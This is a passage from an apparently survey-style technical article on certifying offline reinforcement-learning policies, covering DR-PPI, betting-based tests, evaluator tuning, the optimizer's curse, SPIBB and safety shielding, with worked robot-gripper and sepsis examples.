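A valid test can still use a learned model if real episodes correct its errors. Mandyam and colleagues propose DR-PPI, which combines doubly robust estimation with prediction-powered inference, a way to correct machine-learning predictions with real observations.

They fit a generative model on half the log and simulate the candidate in it. Then they go through the n real episodes in the other half. For each one, they subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state, R̄_sim, from the importance-weighted real return. The estimate is

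Ĵ(π) = (average simulated return) + (1/n) Σ_j [ w(τ_j)R(τ_j) − R̄_sim(s_0,j) ].

The simulated returns cancel on average because both parts of the formula use the same model and the same distribution of starting states. This leaves the average of w(τ)R(τ), which equals the candidate's true return. A bad model therefore makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results uses all the data.

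In the sepsis simulation, the resulting 95% interval ran from −1.45 to −0.26 and contained the true value of −0.56. It was about 25% narrower than an interval from weighted importance sampling, but more than five times as wide as the bootstrapped model's interval, which missed the true value. That interval was narrow largely because it ignored the model's bias.

DR-PPI depends on the importance weights for its validity, so it has the same trouble with long episodes. Mandyam and colleagues cap the largest weights at a level that grows with √n. The interval reaches its stated coverage only in the limit of large n. It was hardly better than importance sampling when the environment was deterministic or the model was poor.

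They also give a method for individual starting states, such as one patient's condition. It builds a band that should contain, with a chosen probability, the difference between a real and a simulated return, and adds it to the average simulated return. But a band that contains most differences need not contain their average. If the real return equals the simulated one in 96% of cases and is 10 points lower in the other 4%, a narrow band around zero contains 96% of the differences but misses their average, which is −0.4. A certificate has to account for rare failures, so the chosen probability has to be high enough to include them.

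### Changing only some decisions

A candidate policy can replace the baseline in only some cases. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a single decision between two treatments. When the learned policy abstains, the baseline decides.

The test is more sensitive when the new policy overrides the baseline only where doing so helps, because cases where both policies act the same contribute exactly zero to the estimated difference. Suppose overriding the baseline improves outcomes by an average of 0.2 in a quarter of cases and has no average effect in the rest, so the overall gain is 0.05. Suppose also that the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 1 wherever the policies disagree. With 1,000 test cases, a policy that overrides the baseline everywhere has an expected 95% lower bound just below zero. A policy that overrides it only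 in the quarter of cases where this helps has the same average gain but half the standard error, so its expected lower bound is about 0.024.

The right cases to leave alone aren't known beforehand, so Sawarni and colleagues train several policies that differ in how readily they abstain. They test the policies in turn on held-out data and return the first one whose lower bound is above zero. With k policies, they run each test at the stricter level δ/k. For five policies and the numbers above, the expected bound falls to about 0.013 but stays positive.

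Across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, at most 5% of the results were worse than the baseline. With 500 cases or fewer, a simpler method without abstention did better. With 1,000 or more, abstention improved results most often and by the most. The same advantage is harder to get from a robot controller, because one different command can change every later state, so the rest of the episode no longer cancels out of the comparison.

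### Betting on logged episodes

Better estimators would tighten the bounds in all these tests. Wang finds how tight the bounds can get when the old policy's action probabilities are known and nothing is assumed about how the environment responds.

The analysis treats certification as a betting game. The test keeps a score that starts at 1, like the money of a gambler who bets that the candidate is better. Each logged episode has the payoff

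X = (w(τ) − 1)R(τ),

whose average is the true improvement Δ. Before each episode, the test picks a stake λ, small enough that the score can't become negative, and then multiplies the score by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better, the score doesn't grow on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The test therefore approves the candidate once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

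Because the inequality covers the whole history of the score, the operator can check it after every episode. Doing that with an ordinary 95% bound would raise the error rate above 5%.

The test can also include side bets on the logged actions. If the old controller chooses its grip by tossing a fair coin, an even-odds bet on the grip gains nothing on average in any environment. But it can offset losses on the main bet, which allows a larger stake.

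The earlier example with small parts shows how much this can help. The old controller uses light and firm grips equally often, with success rates of 70% and 90%. The new one always grips firmly, so Δ is 0.1.

| Logged episode | Probability | Score multiplied by, without side bets | Score multiplied by, with side bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip, success | 45% | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Firm grip, failure | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
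| Light grip, success | 35% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Light grip, failure | 15% | 1 | 1.5 |

Without side bets, the best stake is 0.125, and failures don't change the score because their reward is zero. With side bets, the best stakes are 0.625 on X and 0.5 on the light grip. A failed light grip then counts as evidence for the new controller, and a failed firm grip counts against it. At δ = 0.05, side bets cut the average number of episodes from about 480 to about 92.

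### The certification exponent

No valid test can do better than about 92 episodes on average in this example. Wang proves this by looking at every environment in which the candidate is no better and asking how hard its logs are to distinguish from the real ones. Let P be the distribution of real logged episodes and q the distribution in one of those other environments, under the same old policy. The certification exponent is the smallest KL divergence from P to any such q:

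K\* = min_q KL(P ‖ q).

The average number of episodes that any valid test needs before it approves the candidate is at least

ln(1/δ) / K\*.

In the grip example, the hardest environment to rule out is one in which both grips succeed 80% of the time, because its logs have the same overall success rate as the real ones. Each real episode adds 0.032 on average to the logarithm of the evidence against this environment, and that logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, to rule it out.

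A better strategy depends on P, so Wang's test estimates P from past episodes and updates its bets as the log grows. As δ shrinks, the number of episodes the test needs approaches the lower bound.

The data and candidate determine which of three regimes applies:

- If K\* is zero, no valid test approves the candidate with probability above δ. This happens when the candidate is no better, or when its advantage disappears once unlogged actions get the worst possible reward.
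- If K\* is positive and finite, certification takes a number of episodes proportional to ln(1/δ).
- If K\* is infinite, a single episode of the right kind is proof. Suppose the operator knows that both grips always work on smooth parts, while only the firm grip works on oily ones. The only open question is whether oily parts occur. If they make up 2% of the log, the first one appears after 50 episodes on average and settles the matter for every δ.

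Changing the estimator doesn't change the limit K\*. When the old policy's action probabilities are known, a doubly robust correction only adds terms that average to zero in every possible environment. These terms are bets on the logged actions, and the best betting strategy can already make all of them. A better Q-function can still bring a particular test closer to the limit.

### Episode counts against older tests

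Wang compared the tests at δ = 0.001, mostly on a memory task. A cue appears in a tenth of episodes, and the candidate takes a risky final action only if it saw the cue. Irrelevant actions may come between the cue and the final action. The table gives the median number of episodes before approval.

| Problem | Lower bound on the average | Wang's test | Betting without side bets | HCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
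| Memory task, no irrelevant actions | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 |
| Memory task, one irrelevant action | 60 | 76 | 182 | 2,048 |
| Memory task, two irrelevant actions | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |
| Random two-step problem | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 65,536 |

The HCOPE figures are powers of two because Wang checked that test only at doubling sample sizes, which somewhat exaggerates its disadvantage. In the first two problems, HCOPE also failed to approve the candidate in about a tenth of the repetitions. Most of the reduction in sample size comes from replacing the older bound with a betting test, and the rest comes from side bets.

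Across 24 random problems, Wang's test took between 1.17 and 1.64 times the lower bound. In another experiment, Wang simulated environments in which the candidate was exactly as good as the old policy and the difference was hardest to detect. At δ = 0.05, the test wrongly approved 2.5% of candidates within 1,000 episodes, while HCOPE approved none.

The exact calculation includes every possible episode, so it is practical only for problems with up to a few thousand possible episodes. A faster version handles any observations, including camera images, if the set of actions is finite. On a task with 40 irrelevant steps and a true gain of 0.05, the faster version needed a median of 8,045 episodes to approve the candidate. When the true gain was 0.02, it approved the candidate within 65,536 episodes in only 60% of repetitions.

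### The price of an assumption

Learned models and fitted Q-functions make it possible to approve a candidate with far less data because they rely on assumptions about the environment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the old controller tosses a coin at each of 20 steps, so only about one logged episode in a million matches the new controller's fixed sequence of commands. Reward comes only at the end, and the success rate is 60% for the old controller and 68% for the new one. Wang's bound on K\* then implies that a test without further assumptions needs at least 25 million episodes on average at δ = 0.05.

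If the recorded state is complete, FQE might need only a few thousand episodes. But any test that approves the new controller 90% of the time after 2,000 episodes must also approve it at least 89% of the time in some environment where it is no better. This follows from the same bound and holds for any estimator.

In such an environment, the only change is that episodes matching the whole new sequence earn less at the end. For example, a motor whose temperature isn't logged might overheat after 20 particular commands in a row. FQE assumes this can't happen, and 2,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no evidence either way.

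More generally, Wang proves that a test that takes n episodes on average to approve a truly better candidate will wrongly approve a candidate in the hardest environment with probability at least

exp(−K\* n).

If an assumption makes the best possible test ten times faster by excluding the hardest environment, the false-approval rate in that environment rises from δ to at least about δ^(1/10), which is roughly 50% for δ = 0.001. An assumption that doesn't exclude the hardest environment avoids this risk but doesn't speed up certification.

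Wang measured this trade-off on the memory task by assuming that the irrelevant actions have no effect on later outcomes. The faster test then approved the candidate after about 36 episodes, regardless of how many of these actions there were. In the hardest environment that violates the assumption, the test approved the candidate every time, although the intended false-approval rate was 0.1%. The theory implies a rate there of at least 1.4% with one supposedly irrelevant action, 19% with two and 47% with three.

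The δ on a certificate from FQE or a learned model is therefore conditional on the certificate's assumptions. A good physical argument may justify them, and better logging can sometimes make them testable. For instance, if the operator records the motor's temperature, overheating becomes part of the state. The table below summarises what each test requires and provides.

| Test | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data needed |
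|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain with a bias allowance | The bias is within the allowance, and sampling errors are roughly normal | False approvals at about δ | 2,000 episodes in the worked example |
| HCPI with the exact bound, Thomas and colleagues | Known action probabilities, independent episodes and a known baseline return | False approvals at most δ for any sample size | 900 episodes on Mountain Car, or 400 with cross-validation |
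| HCPI with a t-test or BCa | The same, plus an approximation to the sampling distribution | False approvals at about δ | As few as 50 episodes with BCa when deployment and data collection alternate |
| Bootstrapped FQE, Hao and colleagues | Complete states, a linear and Bellman-complete class, good coverage | Correct error rate in the limit | Depends on coverage and the number of features |
| Bootstrapped model, Radi and colleagues | An accurate model | Approximate, and the error rate can exceed δ | Up to four rounds of 300 episodes on Mountain Car |
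| DR-PPI, Mandyam and colleagues | Known action probabilities and bounded importance weights, but no accurate model | Correct coverage in the limit | Similar to importance sampling, or less with a good model |
| Abstention, Sawarni and colleagues | One decision between two treatments, both well represented in the data | False approvals at about δ | Worked best from 1,000 cases |
| POSTPI, Tse and colleagues | Preferences that reflect the true reward | A result worse than the chosen initial policy with probability at most δ | A dataset of preferences instead of rewards |
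| Betting test, Wang | Known action probabilities and independent episodes | False approvals at most δ, even with a check after every episode | At least ln(1/δ)/K\* episodes on average |

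## What happens when the same data choose the estimator and the policy?

The tests in the previous section assume one candidate policy and one evaluator, both fixed before anyone looks at the test data. In practice, an operator trains many policies, tries several evaluator settings and keeps whatever looks best.

### An evaluator that needs tuning

An engineer can tune a classifier on held-out labels but can't tune fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) or a transition model the same way, because the log contains no returns from the candidate policy. A low one-step error on held-out transitions does not ensure an accurate estimate of those returns.

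FQE's settings can change which policies it ranks highest. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, used FQE to select policies for balancing a simulated bicycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three policies it ranked highest had an average value of 0.239 with one configuration of the regression and 0.878 with another. In a mobile-health simulation, changing one penalty moved the result from 0 to 0.984.

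### Comparing Bellman errors

Suppose the operator has fitted several Q-functions for the same policy and wants the one with the smallest Bellman error. Because of the double-sampling problem, the log doesn't reveal that error directly. Zitovsky and colleagues estimate it with a second regression:

1. Put 80% of the logged trajectories in a training set and 20% in a validation set.
2. Fit the Q-functions Q_1, …, Q_m on the training set.
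3. For each Q_i, fit a function g_i that predicts the target r + γQ_i(s′, π) from the state and action.
4. Keep the Q_i with the smallest average of (Q_i − g_i)² on the validation set.

They designed the method to estimate the best policy's Q-function, where the target uses the largest value at the next state, but the steps are the same for a fixed candidate policy. On four Atari games, they scored the five policies each method ranked highest on a scale from 0% (the five worst available) to 100% (the five best). Their method scored between 65% and 95%. FQE scored 98% on one game and between 34% and 53% on the other three. The second regressions took almost a week per dataset on six high-end processors.

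The second regression also needs a function class, and *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls choosing it another unsolved selection problem. Held-out error can identify the best of several regressions, but it includes the noise in the targets, so it doesn't show how far the best one is from the truth. The method also needs at least one good candidate. When every candidate Q-function in a small test problem had a high Bellman error, the one with the lowest error led to a return of 0.185, while another led to 0.953.

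### Letting the candidates test each other

Tournament methods replace the second regression with comparisons between candidates. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) develops a practical version of one such method, BVFT. For each pair of candidates Q_i and Q_j, BVFT groups logged state-action pairs that have similar values under Q_i and similar values under Q_j. It then averages the targets within each group and measures how far Q_i is from those averages. The score of Q_i is the largest such distance over all Q_j.

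The method has to round the values to form groups. Rounding too coarsely merges situations that differ, while rounding too finely leaves one transition in each group, so the score becomes the misleading squared difference from logged targets. Zhang and Jiang try several levels of rounding and keep the one with the smallest loss. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

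Liu and colleagues, who described the chicken-and-egg problem of tuning evaluators, proposed LSTD-Tournament, which needs no grouping. It gives each candidate the score

L(Q_i) = max_k | E_D[ Q_k(s, a) ( Q_i(s, a) − r − γQ_i(s′, π) ) ] |

and selects the lowest. The bracket isn't squared, so the noise in the targets averages out. In the earlier example with firm and loose grips, the false Q-function had half the squared error of the true one. In the tournament, the true function scores 0 with unlimited data, while the false one scores 0.0625 and loses.

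If the true Q-function is one of the m candidates, the error in the estimated return is at most

24V_max³/σ · √( ln(8m/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here σ measures how well the log separates the true function from its closest rival. Halving this bound takes only four times as much data, but the constant is large. In the grip example, σ is about 0.01, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.03 takes about 38 billion transitions. Both functions there predict the same return, 0.5, so the choice wouldn't even affect the estimate.

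Testing such methods requires candidates of known quality. FQE often diverged in preliminary trials, so Liu and colleagues built the candidates from simulators instead. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 gravity settings in one set of experiments and 15 noise levels in another. One setting served as the real environment and supplied 3,200 logged transitions. The selector then chose a simulator, or its Q-function, to evaluate each of 15 policies. The researchers estimated the Q-values by averaging 128 rollouts of up to 1,024 steps.

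LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Choosing the simulator with the best one-step predictions failed badly in noisy environments, because that criterion favours simulators with too little noise. Selection was hardest when the simulators differed moderately, because very similar ones gave nearly the same return and very different ones were easy to tell apart. But the errors of real evaluators are rarely as regular as a wrong gravity constant.

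A tuning grid often produces nearly identical Q-functions, which make σ tiny and the guarantee weak. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, therefore multiply the bracket by the difference Q_i − Q_j, which equals the error of Q_i if Q_j is the true function. They also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, to limit the influence of a bad Q_j. The table shows the average error in the estimated return after selection.

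| Selection method | Hopper, 60 settings | Hopper with poor coverage, 60 settings | DeepOPE, 220 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences, van der Laan and colleagues | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic version | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised version | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared difference from logged targets | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The Hopper errors are in units of return, while the errors on DeepOPE, a benchmark of simulated control tasks, are fractions of the range between the worst and best policies. On DeepOPE, the methods chose among 60 real FQE fits, and even the best had an average error of almost 60% of that range. The estimate a tournament selects can't be better than the best candidate, and being selected doesn't bound its error.

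The new guarantee also requires a condition on how the candidate policy's behaviour relates to the logged data, and this condition can fail when the candidate differs from the logging policy. Adding more candidates is a smaller problem, since increasing their number from 15 to 1,500 raises the sampling term by about 25% at δ = 0.05.

### Ranking 96 treatment policies

In 2021, Tang and Wiens compared evaluators without tuning them first. They trained 96 policies in a simulator of sepsis treatment by varying the network size, learning rate and number of training iterations. They then ranked the policies using 10,000 separate validation episodes.

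FQE's ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.66 for a learned model. The learned model gave almost every policy a value close to 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its estimates were therefore useless for certification, even though it ranked the policies moderately well.

FQE was also the slowest method, so Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to narrow the 96 policies to 24 and ran FQE only on those. This worked about as well as running it on all 96. But the data were unusually favourable, because treatments in the log were random, which gave good coverage, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Two years later, FQE did poorly on three of the four Atari games, so its high ranking doesn't carry over to every problem.

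### The best of twenty equal candidates

Even when an evaluator's estimate for each policy is unbiased, its estimate for the policy it ranks first is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general. For example, if two or more candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the top-ranked candidate will on average appear better than the baseline.

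| Candidates | Average apparent gain of the best one, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

If twenty controllers are equally good and each one's estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the highest estimate overstates the share of parts that controller places by an average of 2.8 points.

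Estimates from one log usually share some of their error, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.75, the best of twenty exceeds the average estimate by only 0.93 standard errors. But the shared error remains, and if it is positive, all twenty controllers look better than the baseline.

### What a fair test costs

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the log and test it once on another. Splitting the evaluation data in half raises the standard error of the final test by 41%. The policies must also be trained on data separate from the evaluation data.

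Alternatively, the operator can test all k candidates on the full evaluation data, each at level δ/k. For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each lower bound subtracts 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645. Keeping an 80% chance of approving a given good policy takes about 2.2 times as much data. The factor is 1.6 with five candidates, less than the factor of 2 from splitting the data in half, and 2.8 with 100. The correction works only if the operator fixed the list of candidates without using the evaluation data.

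Cross-fitting wastes less data when the evaluator also needs training. The analyst divides the evaluation data into, say, five parts, fits the Q-function on four, computes the estimate on the fifth, and rotates until each part has been used once for estimation. This uses all the data for both fitting and estimation, but requires five fits. The policy must stay fixed throughout. If the analyst retrains it in each round, the estimates are averaged over five different policies, and the deployed policy may not be among them.

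Each further choice can require another split of the data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) presents an evaluator whose main setting works differently across environments. Choosing that setting offline requires one part of the data to construct the test functions, another to fit the value function and a third to compare settings. But more splitting can reduce accuracy. Zitovsky and colleagues found that their second regression was more accurate when it reused the Q-function's training data than when it used a separate dataset half the size.

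*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction, which needs no extra data. Suppose the true gains of new controllers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If each estimated gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, the correction multiplies it by 0.31, so an apparent gain of 2.8 points becomes 0.9. The accuracy of the corrected gain depends on how accurate the assumed distribution of true gains is.

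### Policies that exploit the evaluator

Choosing among twenty finished policies is a mild form of selection. Training a policy to maximise an evaluator's score searches far more policies and favours actions whose value the evaluator overestimates.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method, which evaluates a policy with a predictive model, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. The real programmes may still work. After seeing the critique, researchers behind one of the original estimates established gains with a method that needs no predictive model.

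Splitting the data doesn't solve this problem, because models trained on different halves can have the same bias. In the earlier example with small and large parts, the log contains no firm grips on large parts. A model that ignores size therefore predicts a 90% success rate for the firm grip on every part, whichever half it is trained on. Using one half to choose the policy leads to always gripping firmly, and using the other to evaluate that policy gives an estimate of 90%. If 30% of parts are large, the true rate could be 63%, below the old controller's 68%.

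Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the treatment was random, the model is accurate on held-out data, and its function class contains the true function. Flexible models need regularisation, which pulls uncertain predictions towards a default value, and a policy search can then select actions whose predicted values are too high as a result. Full separation requires four samples: one to fit a model, one to search for a policy, one to fit a new model for evaluation, and one to test the policy. Splitting 2,000 episodes equally leaves 500 for the test, which doubles its standard error compared with using all 2,000, and does not remove the bias that the two models share.

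Importance weighting on held-out episodes avoids the bias from reusing data if the old policy's action probabilities are known. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates policies this way and trains them to balance a high expected value against a good chance of passing the test for improvement.

An evaluator can also favour policies from algorithms that resemble it. In the bicycle and mobile-health experiments, FQE ranked its own training algorithm first in three out of four cases. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) describes a closer connection, in which an agent learns inside a learned model and its return there is the score for its settings. This score can help choose settings for an agent that will learn again in the real environment, but as a forecast of a finished policy's return, it would include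 every modelling error the agent had learned to exploit.

### Repeated questions to one model

Training algorithms such as Uni-O4 use a learned model to accept or reject one update after another. The accuracy measured for AM-Q's comparisons is roughly 80%. If each comparison were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, ten in a row would all be right only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

The errors aren't independent, because every comparison uses the same log, model and Q-function, and successive policies are similar. This correlation can raise the chance that every comparison is correct. Suppose that, over ten updates, 80% of fitted models classify every update correctly and the other 20% classify every update wrongly. If the errors were instead independent, with the same 80% accuracy per update, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 80% to about 11%, and the chance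 of getting all ten wrong would fall from 20% to about one in ten million. The expected number of mistakes is two in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in the runs where the model is bad.

Policy search makes the problem worse because it can repeatedly select for the same model error. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the gripper never drops a part at high speed. A slightly faster controller passes the test and becomes the new baseline, and then an even faster one passes for the same reason. A test that is correct for 80% of typical updates can be wrong for every update in this sequence.

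Using real held-out episodes for each decision removes the model's bias if the test is unbiased, but the search can still adapt to the sampling noise in those episodes. Each answer determines which policy is tested next, so ten yes-or-no answers can lead to 1,023 different tests. To keep the chance of any false acceptance across all of them below δ = 0.05, each test must require a lead of about 3.9 standard errors. For 400 decisions, about as many as Uni-O4 makes, the required lead is more than 23 standard errors. It takes far less data to keep the test episodes out of training and use them once, to compare the final policy with the behaviour policy.

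## Can a policy be built so that its improvement is guaranteed?

The tests so far check whether the log supports a finished policy. The alternative is to restrict the policy during training, so that it departs from the old controller only where the log contains enough evidence.

In the earlier example with 30% large parts, no test could certify a controller that always grips firmly, because the log contains no firm grips on large parts. A controller that grips small parts firmly and copies the old controller on large parts places 75% of parts (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%), up from the old controller's 68%. A test with enough data can certify this 7-point gain, because it depends only on actions in the log.

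Uni-O4's clipped updates also keep a new policy close to the old one, but the limit on how much an action's probability can change doesn't depend on how often that action appears in the log.

### Copying the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) bases the restriction on counts. Its algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows when there are finitely many states and actions.

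1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, and fit a transition model to the counts.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N visits as uncertain.
3. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the old policy gives it.
4. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest Q-value in the fitted model.
5. Recompute the Q-function for the new policy, and repeat from step 3 until the policy stops changing.

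Suppose the old controller, when holding a part, moves slowly 50% of the time, at medium speed 40% and fast 10%. The log contains 1,000 such moves, and N is 200. The fitted model gives success rates of 90% for slow moves, 80% for medium and 95% for fast. Fast moves look best, but the log has only about 100 of them, so SPIBB leaves their probability at 10%. It shifts the other 90% to slow moves.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

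ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and both estimates Ĵ come from the fitted model. The bracket is the estimated gain. SPIBB therefore certifies an improvement only when ζ is below zero, meaning the estimated gain exceeds the first term, as in the margin rule.

The first term limits the model's error at all well-visited pairs at once, so it holds whichever policy the search chooses. The operator can therefore train and certify on the same log, which the tests in the last two sections don't allow. But with 25 states, four actions, returns of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, reducing the first term to 0.1 requires N to be about 31.9 million. At ten steps a second, the arm would need more than a month to try a single action in a single state that many times.

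In practice, people choose a much smaller N. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of exactly this size, where N = 20 was one of the more cautious settings. With N = 20, the first term is about 126. Since no return can exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing, and the evidence for using that setting is experimental.

The evidence for SPIBB is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. The old policy earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the fitted model improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the model's predictions for them rested on one or two samples. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the old policy's return, except when N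 was low and there were only ten logged trajectories.

A variant of SPIBB can also lower the probability of uncertain actions, but never raise it. Although this variant has no guarantee, it was usually both safer and better in these experiments, because the old policy tended to favour good actions and so its rare actions were often bad. When a random policy collected the data instead, the version with the guarantee did slightly better.

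### Getting more out of each visit

The factor 2^|S| in the formula covers the possibility that any action can lead to any state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this factor by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the arm end up in position 1? If not, did it end up in position 2? The answers contain the same information as the original record, and the returns don't change. Each question has only two outcomes, so the required number of visits grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. A second version replaces the general error bound with a tighter one for two outcomes.

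The table gives the visits needed per state-action pair for the settings above.

| Bound | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 31.9 million | 100 million |
| Two outcomes per question | 17.4 million | 20.9 million |
| Two outcomes, tighter bound | 12.5 million | 15.9 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are still infeasible. When they used the formulas only to choose a smaller N with the same nominal ζ, the tightest version began to improve on the old policy in the 25-state grid with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

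Knowledge of the system can reduce the data needed much further. If the gripper slips with the same probability at every position, then every logged grasp helps estimate that probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the counts of all state-action pairs that share their transition probabilities, which cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in two of its test problems. It also removes any action whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action, whatever the probabilities are. This step requires no data, and it reduced the data needed by about as much in two problems.

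Pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many states, and the worst runs fell further below the old policy than with ordinary SPIBB. They stayed within the allowed loss ζ, but that isn't very reassuring, because in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors ζ was about 41 with N = 200 and still about 19 with N = 1,000.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes the cut-off so the new policy can depart partly from the old one at uncertain pairs. Wienhöft and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

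### Handing control back

SPIBB needs the old policy's action probabilities, which an operator may not have if people drove the arm. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for SPIBB when the probabilities are estimated from the log. But Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) found in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that SPIBB can perform much worse with estimated probabilities.

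Their own method avoids the problem by returning control to the old controller or the human operator in states where no action qualifies. An action qualifies if the log contains it at least N times in that state and its estimated value is at least as high as the old policy's. In the remaining states, called decision points, the method considers only qualifying actions. It plans from one decision point to the next, using the logged rewards in between. The result is a short list of changes that a clinician or an engineer can review.

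This approach makes good use of actions that lead to many different states. Suppose the log contains 500 uses of an opening move, each followed by a state that never occurs again. The average return after this move is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the old controller overall. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 returns between 0 and 1 determine the average to within about 0.06, so the move is clearly better when the old controller takes over afterwards. A method that penalises every rarely visited state would reject the move. The error bounds of Sharma and colleagues accordingly depend on N, not on the number of states.

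### Adding a safety shield

A policy with a higher average return can still cause a few disasters, and the old policy isn't necessarily safe either. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a shield that forbids actions too likely to end in an unsafe state. The operator has to specify which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions are possible.

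The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each transition probability, with δ split equally among all possible transitions. On a 64-state grid with four actions and three outcomes per action, an accuracy of ±0.1 at δ = 0.1 takes about 480 visits per state-action pair. The method then computes, for each action, the chance of reaching the goal safely if the true probabilities are the worst within these intervals and the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. If that chance isn't above 1 − θ, the shield forbids the action. SPIBB then improves the policy using only the remaining actions.

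With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that the shield permits leaves a safe continuation with probability at least 1 − θ. The finished policy can still fail with probability greater than θ, because the shield doesn't account for risks already taken. Suppose shaking a part to settle it in the gripper drops it 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, and a careful controller would always succeed if the part wasn't dropped. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits each shake, so a controller may shake the part ten times, after which it still holds the part only 35% of the time.

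The improvement guarantee also uses a different baseline, a shielded version of the old policy that shares the probability of the forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones. If fast moves sometimes drop a part but still place more parts per hour, forbidding them could lower the old policy's return. A new policy could then beat the shielded version and still be worse than the original.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their four test problems 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small datasets, and the difference usually disappeared as the data grew. In the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. N was only 3 in that game, so this result is also experimental and does not rest on SPIBB's guarantee.

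### Scoring by the worst case

Pessimism replaces the count threshold with a worst case. For learned models, the analyst defines a set Ξ of all transition models that are consistent with the data, for example those within a certain L1 distance of the fitted model at each state and action. The analyst then looks for the policy with the highest return in its least favourable model:

max_π min_{M∈Ξ} J_M(π).

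The version for Q-functions keeps every function in the class whose Bellman error on the logged data is small enough, then scores the policy by the lowest return that any of them predicts. Simpler methods subtract a penalty from the value of actions that are rare in that data.

The policy with the best worst-case return isn't necessarily an improvement on the old one. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, maximizing the worst case produced policies that stayed in the middle, where the log had the most transitions, instead of going to the goal. The usual safeguard is to require the new policy's worst-case return to be at least as high as the old policy's best-case return. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that when the models in Ξ differ a lot, even the old policy can fail this comparison with itself.

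They compare the two policies within each model instead. Suppose a short log leaves open whether parts are usually oily or dry.

| | If parts are oily | If parts are dry |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 50% | 80% |
| New controller | 55% | 85% |

The new controller's worst case of 55% is far below the old one's best case of 80%. Yet the new controller is 5 points better in both models. This approach, relative pessimism, maximises the worst-case gain

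G(π) = min_{M∈Ξ} [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) ].

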